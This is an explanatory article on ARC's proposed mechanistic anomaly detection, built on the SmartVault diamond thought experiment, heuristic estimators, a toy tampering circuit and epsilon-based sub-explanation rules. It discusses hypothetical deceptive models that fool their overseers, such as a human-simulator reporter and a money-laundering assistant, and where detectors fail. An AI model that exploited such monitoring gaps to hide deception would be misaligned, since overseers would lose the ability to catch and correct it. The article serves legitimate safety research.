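# Would an explanation of a model's good training behavior expose a new, deceptive cause of the same behavior?

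## The diamond in the vault and the argument built on it

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed AI safety technique for noticing when a machine-learning model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. People first observe the model behaving well on a trusted set of inputs, the training distribution D, and look for an explanation of that behavior in the model's internal workings. When the model later produces a good-looking output on a new input, x*, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that output. If it does not, they flag the input.

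The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the technique in 2022, and researchers still work on it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, a defender receives a trained network and a trusted set of samples, and must distinguish outputs produced by the mechanisms at work in that set from outputs produced by other mechanisms. Good behavior in testing is evidence about later behavior only to the extent that the same causes remain at work, and an observer who sees only outputs may not notice when the causes have changed.

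### A vault that only has to look safe

The idea grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, which combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries those actions out. The system tries many sequences on the predictor. People, or a second model trained to imitate their judgments, evaluate the predicted videos, and the vault executes a sequence whose video looks good.

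This arrangement selects for a video in which the diamond appears safe, whether or not it is safe. Usually the two go together, but in an example from Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A search for good-looking videos does not rule out actions that help the thief do this. Alexander adds that a million training cases in which the diamond was safe, and people thought it was safe, cannot settle whether the system has learned to keep the diamond safe or to make people think it is safe.

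More cameras would help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues thought them worth having but did not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might get around any given set of sensors. They also disliked the prospect of owners adding sensors indefinitely to protect a diamond from their own security system. Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2021 report, told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that the diamond always represents a human who is happy, healthy and alive. The cameras represent whatever evidence anyone has that the person is well.

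The predictor also has to predict the video correctly when there has been tampering. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has tampered with the lens, then something in its computation presumably reflects what the thief did. In that sense the model "knows" about the tampering, though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting such facts from the model. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as giving models an incentive to honestly answer straightforward questions that have an unambiguous answer the model knows.

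The obvious way to do this is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it on questions whose answers people are sure of. Christiano and colleagues found that two very different reporters would pass that training. One, the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. On easy questions the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to see, because the human simulator still reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training data make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

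In its appendices, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Both the direct translator and the human simulator will tend to say the diamond is in the room at minute eleven if they said so at minute ten. The direct translator does so because the predictor's representation of the diamond persists, and the human simulator because it looks for a story that fits the pictures. Tracing the reason for the consistency might therefore tell them apart. The report calls this probably its most exciting approach, but concedes that it has no good answer to what a "reason" is.

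Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned to the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. By then, ARC had moved almost all its ELK work onto this idea. The new version starts from the predictor and a regularity in its output, such as "the diamond appears to stay in the vault", over a set of cases in which nobody tampered with anything. The aim is to find the normal reason for the regularity and then check, for each new input on which the diamond again appears to stay, whether it appears to stay for that reason. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum post, Christiano (2022) wrote that ARC had first tried simple options that avoided philosophical problems, had given up on these "easy outs", and was now trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

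### Two answers to "why does it predict a diamond?"

To show a diamond, a prediction needs millions of pixels in the right pattern, views from several cameras that agree, and a stone that keeps its shape and position from one moment to the next. Random outputs would almost never look like this, so the regularity needs an explanation.

Christiano distinguishes two explanations of this pattern. The first is that training made the model match reality, and in reality the cameras keep recording a diamond. He calls this explanation teleological because it appeals to what the model is for. The second, the mechanistic explanation, is written Π from here on. It ignores where the model came from and treats it as a set of weights, the numbers that training has fixed inside the network, then shows how this computation yields this pattern on this distribution of inputs. He expects a mechanistic explanation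 to exist because the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that once the weights are known, their history adds nothing to an account of what they do.

Only a mechanistic explanation can help detect a theft. The teleological explanation is the same whether or not someone has tampered with the camera. Training made the predictor match what cameras record, and a camera with a photograph of the diamond over its lens records a diamond, so the predictor outputs a diamond. A mechanistic explanation can differ, at least in principle, because in the tampered case the computation reaches the same picture through different intermediate steps.

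The form of Π depends on the model. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties, which would make the explanation short. A predictor that simulates physics needs a longer explanation, which derives the diamond's persistence from how photons reflect off atoms. Christiano wants an argument that such a model, given a diamond at one moment, will usually predict one at the next. He does not expect a proof, only an argument that gives reason to expect this result and that further considerations could overturn. ARC's candidate tool for such arguments is the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it receives.

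The explanation also doesn't have to be readable by anyone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats MAD as a way to flag actions taken for abnormal reasons even without a satisfactory description of what the parts of the network do. This makes the problem easier than full interpretability, but it has a drawback, which Ramana Kumar pointed out in the forum discussion. A mechanistic explanation describes circuits and activations and never has to mention diamonds. Suppose a group of circuits does something on D that resembles object permanence but isn't really object permanence. On a new input, those circuits might produce the usual picture in the usual way even though the diamond is gone. Π would still cover the output, but the explanation people care about (there was a diamond, and the cameras worked) would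 be false.

Christiano replied that this did not seem possible to him. He allowed the model's concepts to be arbitrarily alien, provided they gave rise to the appearance of stable diamonds. He asked for a concrete case, starting with what is physically happening to keep the picture on the screen. He had not found such a case, but he had no proof that none exist. He thought a more careful answer would require a clearer notion of explanation.

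### The perfect replica

The best test of the intuition is a robbery that leaves no trace. Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and the normal explanation for an unchanging picture has two steps:

- the image in each frame comes from light that reflects off the atoms in front of the camera;
- the arrangement of those atoms barely changes between one frame and the next.

These steps imply that consecutive frames look alike. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, and the video does not change. If the fake is made of glass, the second step is false because the atoms are different. The frames still match because the robber noted how the diamond looked and built an object to reflect light the same way. If a photograph is placed over the lens instead, the first step fails because the light no longer comes from the atoms on the pedestal.

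In the hardest version, the robber's replica matches the diamond down to the position of each atom. It reflects light normally, and its atoms in the second frame are arranged exactly as the diamond's were in the first. Both steps of the explanation seem to be true, so the explanation appears to still hold after the theft.

According to Christiano, the normal explanation does not cover the theft, because its second step, that the atoms' arrangement carries over from one frame to the next, is justified only for small disturbances. Atoms in a diamond sit in a potential well, a dip in energy deep enough that small fluctuations do not shake them out of place. Tearing the diamond off its pedestal is an enormous disturbance, so the potential well gives no reason to expect the old arrangement on the pedestal a fraction of a second later. The arrangement is there because the robber copied it. If the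 robber's hand had slipped during the copying, the second frame would have shown a different stone, whereas a slight jolt to an undisturbed diamond would not have changed the picture. The atoms in the second frame are arranged as before, but they did not stay in place, as the normal explanation requires.

The 2021 report has an earlier version of this example, in which someone removes a chair at 7:05 pm and replaces it with one chosen to look identical. Christiano and colleagues were willing to leave open when a thing counts as "the same chair", but they rejected the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They noticed that cases of this kind, from cameras pointed at moving pictures to actors hired to look happy, all break the normal causal story. After that, the scene could look like almost anything, and it keeps looking normal only because somebody did extra work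 to make it look that way. Christiano goes further and suggests that if a robber did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define what the robber did as not stealing it.

Π explains the predictor's computation, and the atoms matter only because this predictor simulates them. If it did not predict the robber, it would still predict the correct picture through its usual computation, and MAD would find no anomaly. MAD can therefore expose a theft only if the model has in some way inferred it, and ELK has the same limit.

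### Strange inputs and strange processing

Ordinary anomaly detection is an old and useful technique. In the interview with Filan, Xu described a factory whose staff don't know what a bad widget is but know that the average widget is good. They measure several properties of each widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on at least two. One could treat a model's inputs the same way and distrust any that look unlike D.

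MAD puts the anomaly somewhere else. Christiano states the problem with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. Over D the value of f varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x* the quantity of interest is the deviation

f(x*) − E[f],

and the question is how much of it comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much from something new. Say the average over D is 0.5, because the diamond appears safe in half the cases, and the new input gives 1. An outlier detector would examine x* itself. MAD examines the extra 0.5 and tries to trace it to its sources inside the model.

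Either method can flag a case that the other would not. Suppose a model has learned to add and receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. The input is an outlier, but the model may add the numbers with the same algorithm as always, and Xu would not want that flagged. In the opposite case, the input looks ordinary but the processing is new. Christiano gives the example of a language model continuing a story in which one event happened at 12:03 pm. The model puts the next event at 12:04. Normally that is because the events were a minute apart, but it could also be because the second was due almost exactly twenty-four hours after the first. The passage need not look odd to anyone, even though the model computed 12:04 in a different way.

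*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a paper on ARC's formal approach, defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model acts in a seemingly reasonable way through anomalous internal mechanisms. It adds that detecting one may require reasoning about the model's internal structure, not just better statistics on the inputs.

### Six premises

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a general form of the argument, without the diamond. A network earns high average reward over D according to a reward model, and the hope is to learn the reasons for that reward while training the network. High reward on a new input then plays the role of the camera's picture. The bad case might be tampering or a deceptive policy, meaning a model that behaves well in training because this serves another goal, and that would behave differently once good behavior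 stopped serving that goal.

ARC hopes that one method will catch both. Xu told Filan that people would take a fingerprint of the model's reasoning on D, where they can measure how good the consequences of that reasoning are, and then make sure the model keeps reasoning that way elsewhere. If the fingerprint doesn't match, they can reject the proposed plan, or shut the model down and retrain it on the input that caused the mismatch. Christiano grants that shutting down may be inadequate when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

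Set out in full, with the assumption that D itself is free of tampering, the argument needs six premises.

1. **The good behavior on D has a mechanistic explanation, Π.** This fails if part of the behavior is a brute coincidence of the weights, or if no workable definition of "explanation" exists.
2. **Someone can find Π.** It might exist and still take far more computation to discover than anyone could afford.
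3. **Π is specific enough to leave out causes that are absent from D.** An explanation loose enough to cover a photograph over the lens would break this premise.
4. **Deception is such a cause.** It is not, if a deceptive goal was already producing the good behavior on D, because a complete Π would then include it.
5. **One can check whether Π covers a given output.** This fails if two mechanisms can lead to the same output and no efficient procedure can tell which of them was at work.
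6. **Harmless inputs mostly stay covered.** The premise is false if an honest new way of stopping a thief looks as foreign to Π as tampering does.

The first five premises would be enough to get every deception flagged, but they would also allow a detector that flags nearly everything. The premise about harmless inputs is meant to rule that out. It is in tension with the requirement that Π be specific. A narrow Π excludes tampering but is likely to exclude honest novelty too, while a Π broad enough to include the novelty may also include the tampering. The vault story cannot establish whether any Π includes honest novelty and excludes tampering, because that depends on how models actually work.

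People close to the proposal disagree about where it is weakest. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if the approach fails, the most likely reason is that nobody can define explanations or that nobody can find them for the behaviors that matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise identifies better ways of splitting a network into its mechanisms as the main need, because current methods show which internal features are active but not which mechanisms are. Filan, questioning Xu, instead doubted that a model that had planned its betrayal from the start would do anything mechanistically new on the day it acted, and suspected that a model inventing a new drug would. Xu said this was, in some sense, the heart of the issue.

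## A formal test that predicts the new output from the old explanation

Using an explanation as a detector requires a way to compute whether it covers a given output. In ARC's approach, an algorithm takes Π, the explanation of the model's good behavior on D, and uses it to predict how well the model will do on the new input x*. If the model does well where Π gives no reason to expect it, something outside Π must be responsible.

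### Estimating from arguments

The algorithm is the heuristic estimator, G (for "guesser"). It takes a quantity Y, defined by an exact mathematical expression, and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). Nobody has built a general one, but mathematicians make estimates of this kind informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so the interval should contain roughly 1,000 primes. We can be quite confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, although proving this might take more computation than anyone could carry out. The estimate would change if someone discovered a new regularity in the primes.

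ARC shows how G should behave on a smaller problem. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates the roots, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is the average, 4.5. With no arguments, G should estimate the sum as twenty times 4.5, or 90. An argument π101 computes the first digit, which is 5. Given π101, G can replace one 4.5 with a 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, π102, computes the next digit, which is 4, and brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty arguments, G should reach the exact sum, 78.

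Each argument changes the estimate only for the digit it concerns, and it can do so without determining the digit. For example, an argument that narrowed a digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8 would raise the estimate from 4.5 to 6.5.

G only combines the arguments it receives, even though any computer could find all twenty digits at once. Its estimate is therefore only as good as those arguments. ARC compares G with a proof verifier, a program that checks a proof somebody else has written and does not look for a better one. Even in trivial arithmetic, G should always estimate the constant 2 as 2, but it need not estimate 2 × 2 as 4 until it receives an argument that includes the multiplication.

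### From an average to a single input

In the test, Y is the model's loss, a number that is low when the output is good. Write M for the model and L(x, M(x)) for its loss on an input x. The loss may itself come from a network trained to predict human ratings, in which case a low loss means only that the output looks good to that network. The test in the 2024 paper has three steps:

1. Find arguments Π for which G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π) is low.
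2. Take a new input x* on which the actual loss is also low, and compute G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).
3. If this estimate is low, the reasons for the good behavior on D also account for x*. If it is high, flag x* as a mechanistic anomaly.

The first step depends on G's starting estimate. With no arguments, G has no information about the structure of M, so it should estimate a high loss, as it would for a network with random weights. Arguments about what M's weights do then lower the estimate. The test requires the actual loss on x* to be low because a high loss would already reveal that something had gone wrong.

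Suppose a model acts as a financial assistant, buying stocks and moving money between accounts. Its loss is low on D because it makes good financial decisions, but its loss is low on x* because it launders money in a way the loss function doesn't penalize. Arguments about how the model picks sound investments are no reason to expect a low loss from money laundering, so the estimated loss on x* should stay high.

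An argument about an average does not obviously apply to one new input. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* proposes to connect the two through features, which are quantities computed from the model's activations, such as the product of three activations. It would explain the good performance on D in terms of these features, then use the same features to predict the reward on x*. Π would then work like a set of instructions for computing and combining certain quantities, which G could follow on any input. If the good result on x* came from somewhere else in the network, the prediction would not reflect it.

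### Shortcuts that would disable the test

Anyone can calculate the loss on x* without G by running M on x*, and the second step assumes that somebody has. If G also ran M, its estimate would equal the actual loss on every input and the test would never flag anything. The estimate is useful only because G works from less than the full computation.

Π can contain the same shortcut. Suppose an argument tells G to run M on whatever input it receives and return the loss. That would give the right average over D and the right loss on x* without explaining anything, so the arguments must also meet some standard. One candidate in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* is surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for every computation it contains. A short account of why the loss is low then scores better than a case-by-case calculation of the loss.

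Such a penalty would not stop people from misleading G with a one-sided selection of arguments. For example, if Y is a sum of many terms, an argument might compute all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. The paper leaves open whether G should return the inflated total or detect the selection.

Sampling is a less obvious shortcut. Suppose people measure M's loss on ten thousand inputs from D, find it low every time, and put "the loss is low on inputs like these" into Π. This is good statistical evidence about D, but it doesn't explain how M achieves the low loss. If G applied the assumption to x*, it would predict a low loss whether or not somebody had tampered with the camera. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), sampling lets people infer that a result has a reason without learning anything about the reason.

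ARC's illustration uses a function that takes a string of n bits, so that there are 2^n possible inputs. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. G then evaluates the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. ARC wants G to return

100 / 2^n,

which for n = 20 is about 0.0001. The checked inputs add 100 to the total, and G has no structural reason to change its estimate of 0 for all the rest. If the function does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, but G may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

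Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, states the ban more generally in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), where he says we should never assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule also applies inside the network, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't justify assuming that they are correlated on the rest.

The rule does allow people to choose at random which inputs to examine. Winer's example is estimating how many numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Each such number is assigned +1 and every other number −1, and the goal is to estimate the average. After examining m numbers, a sampling method divides the sum of their values by m. A mechanistic method divides the same sum by 2^30, because it still estimates 0 for every unexamined number. If 1,000 numbers gave a sum of 40, the first method would return 0.04 and the second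 about 0.00000004.

Winer makes an exception for real data, accepting samples as evidence about the world but not about the model. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, so that has to be observed. Unlike nature, the model's parameters have been heavily optimized by training to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

### A circuit that can be worked by hand

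ARC's 2022 post on MAD contains a small causal diagram of the vault in which each node is the OR of its parents, meaning that the node is true if at least one parent is true. In two lines, it comes to this:

- camera looks fine = diamond safe OR tampering
- diamond safe = no theft attempted OR clever defense

Let the loss be 0 if the camera's picture looks normal and 1 if it does not. On D, nobody attempts a theft or tampers with anything, so the picture always looks normal and the average loss is 0. By default, G estimates that the picture will not look normal, just as it would estimate that a random network does badly. It changes this estimate only if a chain of links in Π leads from something true of the input to a normal picture.

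G estimates the average loss on D as 1 when it has no arguments. Now let Π contain only the chain "no theft → diamond safe → camera looks fine". No input in D involves a theft, so the chain applies to every input and the estimate falls to 0, which is correct. This completes the first step of the test, and G can now use Π on new inputs.

| New input | Actual loss | Estimate from Π | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
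| No theft, no tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft hidden by tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft that nobody stops or hides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No theft, but tampering anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is the estimate minus the actual loss. On an ordinary night it is 0. When tampering hides a theft, the camera image looks normal, but the only chain in Π starts from "no theft", which is false. G therefore predicts a loss of 1, and the test flags the input. A clever defense against theft would produce the same gap, which is a serious problem. If nobody stops or hides the theft, the gap is 0, but the camera shows the loss anyway.

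In the last row, someone has tampered with the camera on a night with no thief, and the test does not flag it. The old reason is enough by itself to make the camera look fine, and the test does not check for a second reason. One could defend this result because the diamond is safe, but the owner would probably still want to know about the tampering.

In this circuit, either shortcut would remove the gap in the one row where it matters. If G evaluated the circuit, it would return 0 whenever the camera looked fine. G would also return 0 if Π consisted of the observation that the camera had looked fine on a thousand earlier nights, and G extended that to the next night.

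The circuit also shows a weakness in the first step. If we add the link "tampering → camera looks fine" to Π, the estimated average loss on D is still 0, because D contains no tampering. The larger Π therefore still passes the first step. But on the input with the hidden theft, it predicts a normal picture, and the gap falls from 1 to 0. A low estimated loss on D is therefore not enough to identify the right Π. ARC describes the second estimate as using only the facts *necessary* to explain the low loss on D, so the test needs some way to exclude unnecessary facts.

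### The earlier version

The 2022 version of the test asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons capture. Let f be 1 if the diamond appears safe and 0 if it does not. In the later notation, the deviation then splits into two parts:

f(x*) − E[f] = (G(f(x*) | Π) − E[f]) + (f(x*) − G(f(x*) | Π)).

The first part is what the old explanation predicts for x*, relative to the average. The second part is what the explanation misses, and in the toy circuit it equals the gap in the table.

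Suppose D also contains thefts that nobody stops or hides, and they make up half the cases. Then E[f] is 0.5. On a new night without a theft, f is 1 and Π predicts 1, so the normal reasons account for the whole deviation of 0.5. If tampering hides a theft, f is again 1, but Π predicts 0. The first part is then −0.5, because Π predicts a worse picture than average, and the unexplained part is 1.

The 2022 version assumes that f varies on D and looks for the sources of that variation. If the diamond appears safe in every case in D, as in the original toy example, then E[f] is 1 and the deviation is 0, leaving no variation to explain even when somebody has tampered with the camera. The 2024 version avoids this problem by comparing the model with a random network. Even a model that never fails on D does far better than random weights would, and that difference needs an explanation.

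### The search for a well-behaved estimator

The toy example works because its rule for G is obvious and somebody has already drawn the circuit. For a real network, Π would contain many arguments about overlapping parts of the computation, and G would have to merge them into one number without counting anything twice. ARC has tried to define G by listing properties that any reasonable estimator should have. People can disagree indefinitely about what a reasonable estimator would do, but a precise list lets them ask whether an efficient algorithm with those properties exists.

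Two of the properties have, in ARC's words, "stood the test of time". The first is linearity, which means that the estimate of aX + bY should equal a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. The second is respect for proofs. If somebody proves that Y is at least 0, G should be able to take that proof as an argument and never afterwards estimate Y as negative. These two requirements are too weak, because an algorithm can meet both for Boolean circuits and still change its estimates when it receives arguments that contain no useful information.

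The 2024 paper looked for a third property in the idea that G should not be able to predict its own errors. If G could tell that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it. One way of writing this down is *iterated estimation*. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, let Π′ contain only π101 and let Π contain π102 as well. With the first argument alone, G estimates the sum as 90.5. Its estimate of its later estimate, given both arguments, should also be 90.5. The second argument will lower the figure to 90, but G cannot predict this before processing that argument. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that G's errors also be uncorrelated, by G's own estimate, with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or fewer.

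These attractive properties do little to narrow the search. G might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule that returns its present estimate whenever it has to estimate one of its own future estimates. This rule would not improve G's other estimates. The equations also apply G to expressions that contain G, so they do not determine what G should return even for a simple expression.

The paper therefore tried *accuracy*, which replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over a chosen collection of expressions. If X is some easily computed predictor of Y, the requirement is

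average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X = 0.

The error must therefore have no remaining connection with X. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁. The product of this error and c₁ averages 2 instead of 0, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ would correct the estimate.

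ARC rejected accuracy after testing it on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of several random variables that follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0. The answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables allow three pairings, and twenty allow more than 650 million. Some partial sums are easy to compute even when they cover a huge number of pairings, so a natural approach is to use two of them as predictors and merge them. Linear regression would give an accurate merge, but the correct weights depend on how much the two sums overlap. The paper shows that computing this merge is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody expects to solve efficiently. This result does not rule out an efficient merge that avoids regression, though the researchers conjecture that none exists.

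The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one entry from each row and column. There are simple estimates based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. Regression can combine these three into an estimate that meets the accuracy requirement, but the result is sometimes negative for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. A more natural formula multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the estimate based on all entries. It is never negative for such matrices, but it fails the accuracy requirement.

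Accuracy also depends on which expressions one averages over, and there seems to be no principled way to choose them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* concludes that G should still satisfy some version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but offers none that the researchers find satisfactory.

### Another notion of explanation

The test could use causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, instead of heuristic estimators. In 2022 ARC named this method as another possible way to define an explanation. Researchers hypothesize which parts of a network matter for a behavior, then replace the activations of the other parts with activations from different inputs. If the behavior survives, the replaced parts were probably irrelevant, as hypothesized.

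In the toy circuit, the hypothesis would be that only the chain from "no theft" to the camera matters. To test the hidden theft, one would keep "no theft" at its actual value, false, and take the values of the other two inputs from a night in D, when there was neither tampering nor a clever defense. The camera would no longer look fine, so the original picture must have depended on something outside the hypothesis. Unlike G, this procedure needs no theory of estimation, because it only runs the network with some values swapped. But somebody still has to find the right hypothesis, and one that also kept the tampering link would hide the theft just as the larger Π did. ARC expected the two approaches to have similar difficulties.

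### The state of the formal problem in 2026

By the time the 2024 paper appeared, ARC had begun to favor a different approach, representing an explanation as a statistical model of the network's activations. In 2025 it turned to a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. The principle is roughly that every network architecture has an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network, can estimate that network's average output at least as well as random sampling would in the same time, without relying on sampling.

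In the first version of this principle, the explanation could simply contain the right answer for the estimator to copy. ARC closed that loophole by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and requiring good estimates of the average for a typical choice of that input. The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term that still has no formal definition, so ARC relies on its researchers' shared sense of what it means.

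ARC has made progress on this goal with an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a standard type of network, more efficiently than sampling does when the weights are random. This is mainly relevant to the first step of the test, which concerns an average. The second step needs an estimate of the output for one particular input, based on an explanation that includes the right mechanisms and omits the others, and better estimates of averages do not provide that.

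Winer wrote in 2026 that the hope behind MAD sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He says he cannot begin to explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. MAD is the only one of the five ingredients in his outline of ARC's plan that is marked optional. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible, but work on it is mostly "on the back burner" while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss.

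The organization is still pursuing the broader aim. In *returning to arc*, its returning executive director said a main focus for the following six months would be building techniques to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and then using those explanations to detect and address misalignment.

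## Deciding which parts of an explanation may be trusted

In the toy circuit, adding the link from tampering to a normal picture made Π useless as a detector without changing its estimate on D. In a real model, that link may well belong in Π. ARC pointed out in a 2022 post that tampering can have some probability under the training distribution even if no training example contains it. For example, a predictor might assign a 1-in-2,000 chance that somebody has tampered with the cameras on an ordinary night. A full explanation of why it so often predicts a diamond would then include that possibility.

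Π would have many other parts. Christiano imagines a messy model with perhaps a thousand heuristics, each of which can explain why a picture stays the same. None of them is labeled good or bad, and the people who run the test may not understand them. He therefore proposes judging the parts only by how much of the behavior on D they explain, regardless of what they are about.

### The rule

A sub-explanation, written Π′, is a selection of some of the mechanisms in Π, with the others left out. The rule has five steps:

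1. Find an explanation Π of the behavior on D, such as "the diamond appears safe".
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad causes on D.
3. Call a sub-explanation *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D.
4. Take a new input x* on which the diamond again appears safe. Work out how much of this result each plausibly good sub-explanation explains, and keep the smallest amount.
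5. If that amount is low, flag x*.

One sub-explanation contains all the good mechanisms and none of the bad ones. Nobody knows which one it is, but it must be plausibly good, because the bad causes it leaves out account for less than ε of the behavior. It therefore explains x* at least as well as the worst plausibly good candidate does. If the worst candidate explains x* well, so do the good mechanisms. If it explains x* badly, the cause may be tampering or something legitimate but rare, and the rule treats both cases as tampering.

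Mark Xu described the same idea to Filan with a threshold of 99.9%. Suppose that leaving a mechanism out of the explanation preserves 99.9% of what the explanation accounts for on D, but nothing of what it accounts for on the new input. According to Xu, people should then suspect that the model is doing something quite different from what it did in training.

### Five reasons for a safe-looking diamond

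Christiano first states the rule for a simple case with N separate reasons, only one of which can be at work on any given input. If their probabilities are p₁ to p_N, a set S of reasons is plausibly good when

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

Suppose the diamond appears safe on every night in D, for one of five reasons:

- nobody comes near the vault (0.60);
- a thief comes but cannot open the door (0.25);
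- an alarm scares the thief away (0.10);
- a trap in the floor catches the thief (0.0495);
- somebody tampers with the cameras (0.0005).

These probabilities add up to 1. At ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999 of the behavior. The set without tampering qualifies because it explains 0.9995, but the set without the trap explains only 0.9505. This leaves two plausibly good sets, one with all five reasons and one without tampering. On a night when the locked door stopped a thief, both sets explain the picture, so the minimum is 1 and the rule doesn't flag the input. On a night with tampering, the smaller set doesn't explain the picture, so the minimum is 0 and the rule flags the input.

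At ε = 0.05, a set needs to explain only 0.95. It can leave out the trap, the tampering or both, since the other three reasons add up to exactly 0.95. The rule therefore also flags every night the trap caught a thief, although nothing bad happened to the diamond.

| ε | A set must explain at least | Reasons it can leave out | Flags per 10,000 nights from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | none | 0 |
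| 0.001 | 0.999 | tampering | 5, all tampering |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | tampering, trap | 500, of which 5 are tampering |

The top row shows the opposite mistake. If ε is smaller than the probability of tampering, every plausibly good set has to include tampering, so the rule never flags it.

When the reasons are separate, the procedure reduces to flagging an input if the reason behind it accounts for at most ε of the behavior on D. Any ε from 0.0005 up to, but not including, 0.0495 gives the right answer here, because tampering is much rarer than the rarest honest reason. If the trap had a probability of 0.0003, no ε would catch the tampering without also flagging the trap. Because the rule detects rarity, it works only to the extent that bad causes are rarer on D than good ones.

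### Searching through the combinations

The mechanisms in a real network would overlap, and several might contribute to the same output. The minimum could then be any fraction between 0 and 1, and finding it would require a search. A thousand mechanisms allow 2^1000 sub-explanations, which is too many to try them all.

In the forum discussion of ARC's post, Charlie Steiner worried that the detector would have to be a second AI, and that people might then need a third to check it. Christiano replied that no second AI was intended. Finding an explanation and then finding a suitable sub-explanation are both problems in NP, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check even when it is hard to find. He thought it reasonable to expect such problems to be easier from a safety point of view, since people could verify the results formally.

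This reply gives more reason to trust flags than passes. If a search finds a sub-explanation that covers D and fails on x*, anyone can check it, and the flag is justified under the rule. But x* passes only if no such sub-explanation exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that. A weak search would overestimate the minimum and could let tampering through. To trust a pass, people would need some guarantee about how thorough the search was.

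### A billion kinds of object permanence

The trap example produces a false alarm because ε is needlessly large. Christiano gives a case where false alarms occur on inputs from D even when ε is tiny. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond's stable appearance comes from a billion equally important factors, such as a billion types of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. That type accounts for exactly one billionth of the behavior, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave it out, and the rule then can't distinguish this case from tampering.

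The same is true of every other type, so if each input depends on a single type, the rule flags all of D. Christiano still considers such false positives mild and manageable, and offers two remedies.

One way to stop the false alarms is to make ε so small, say 0.9 billionths, that no sub-explanation could leave out even one type of object permanence. But ε must be larger than the total probability of the bad causes, so this works only if tampering is rarer than any single type. People would have to make the data cleaner before they could safely lower ε.

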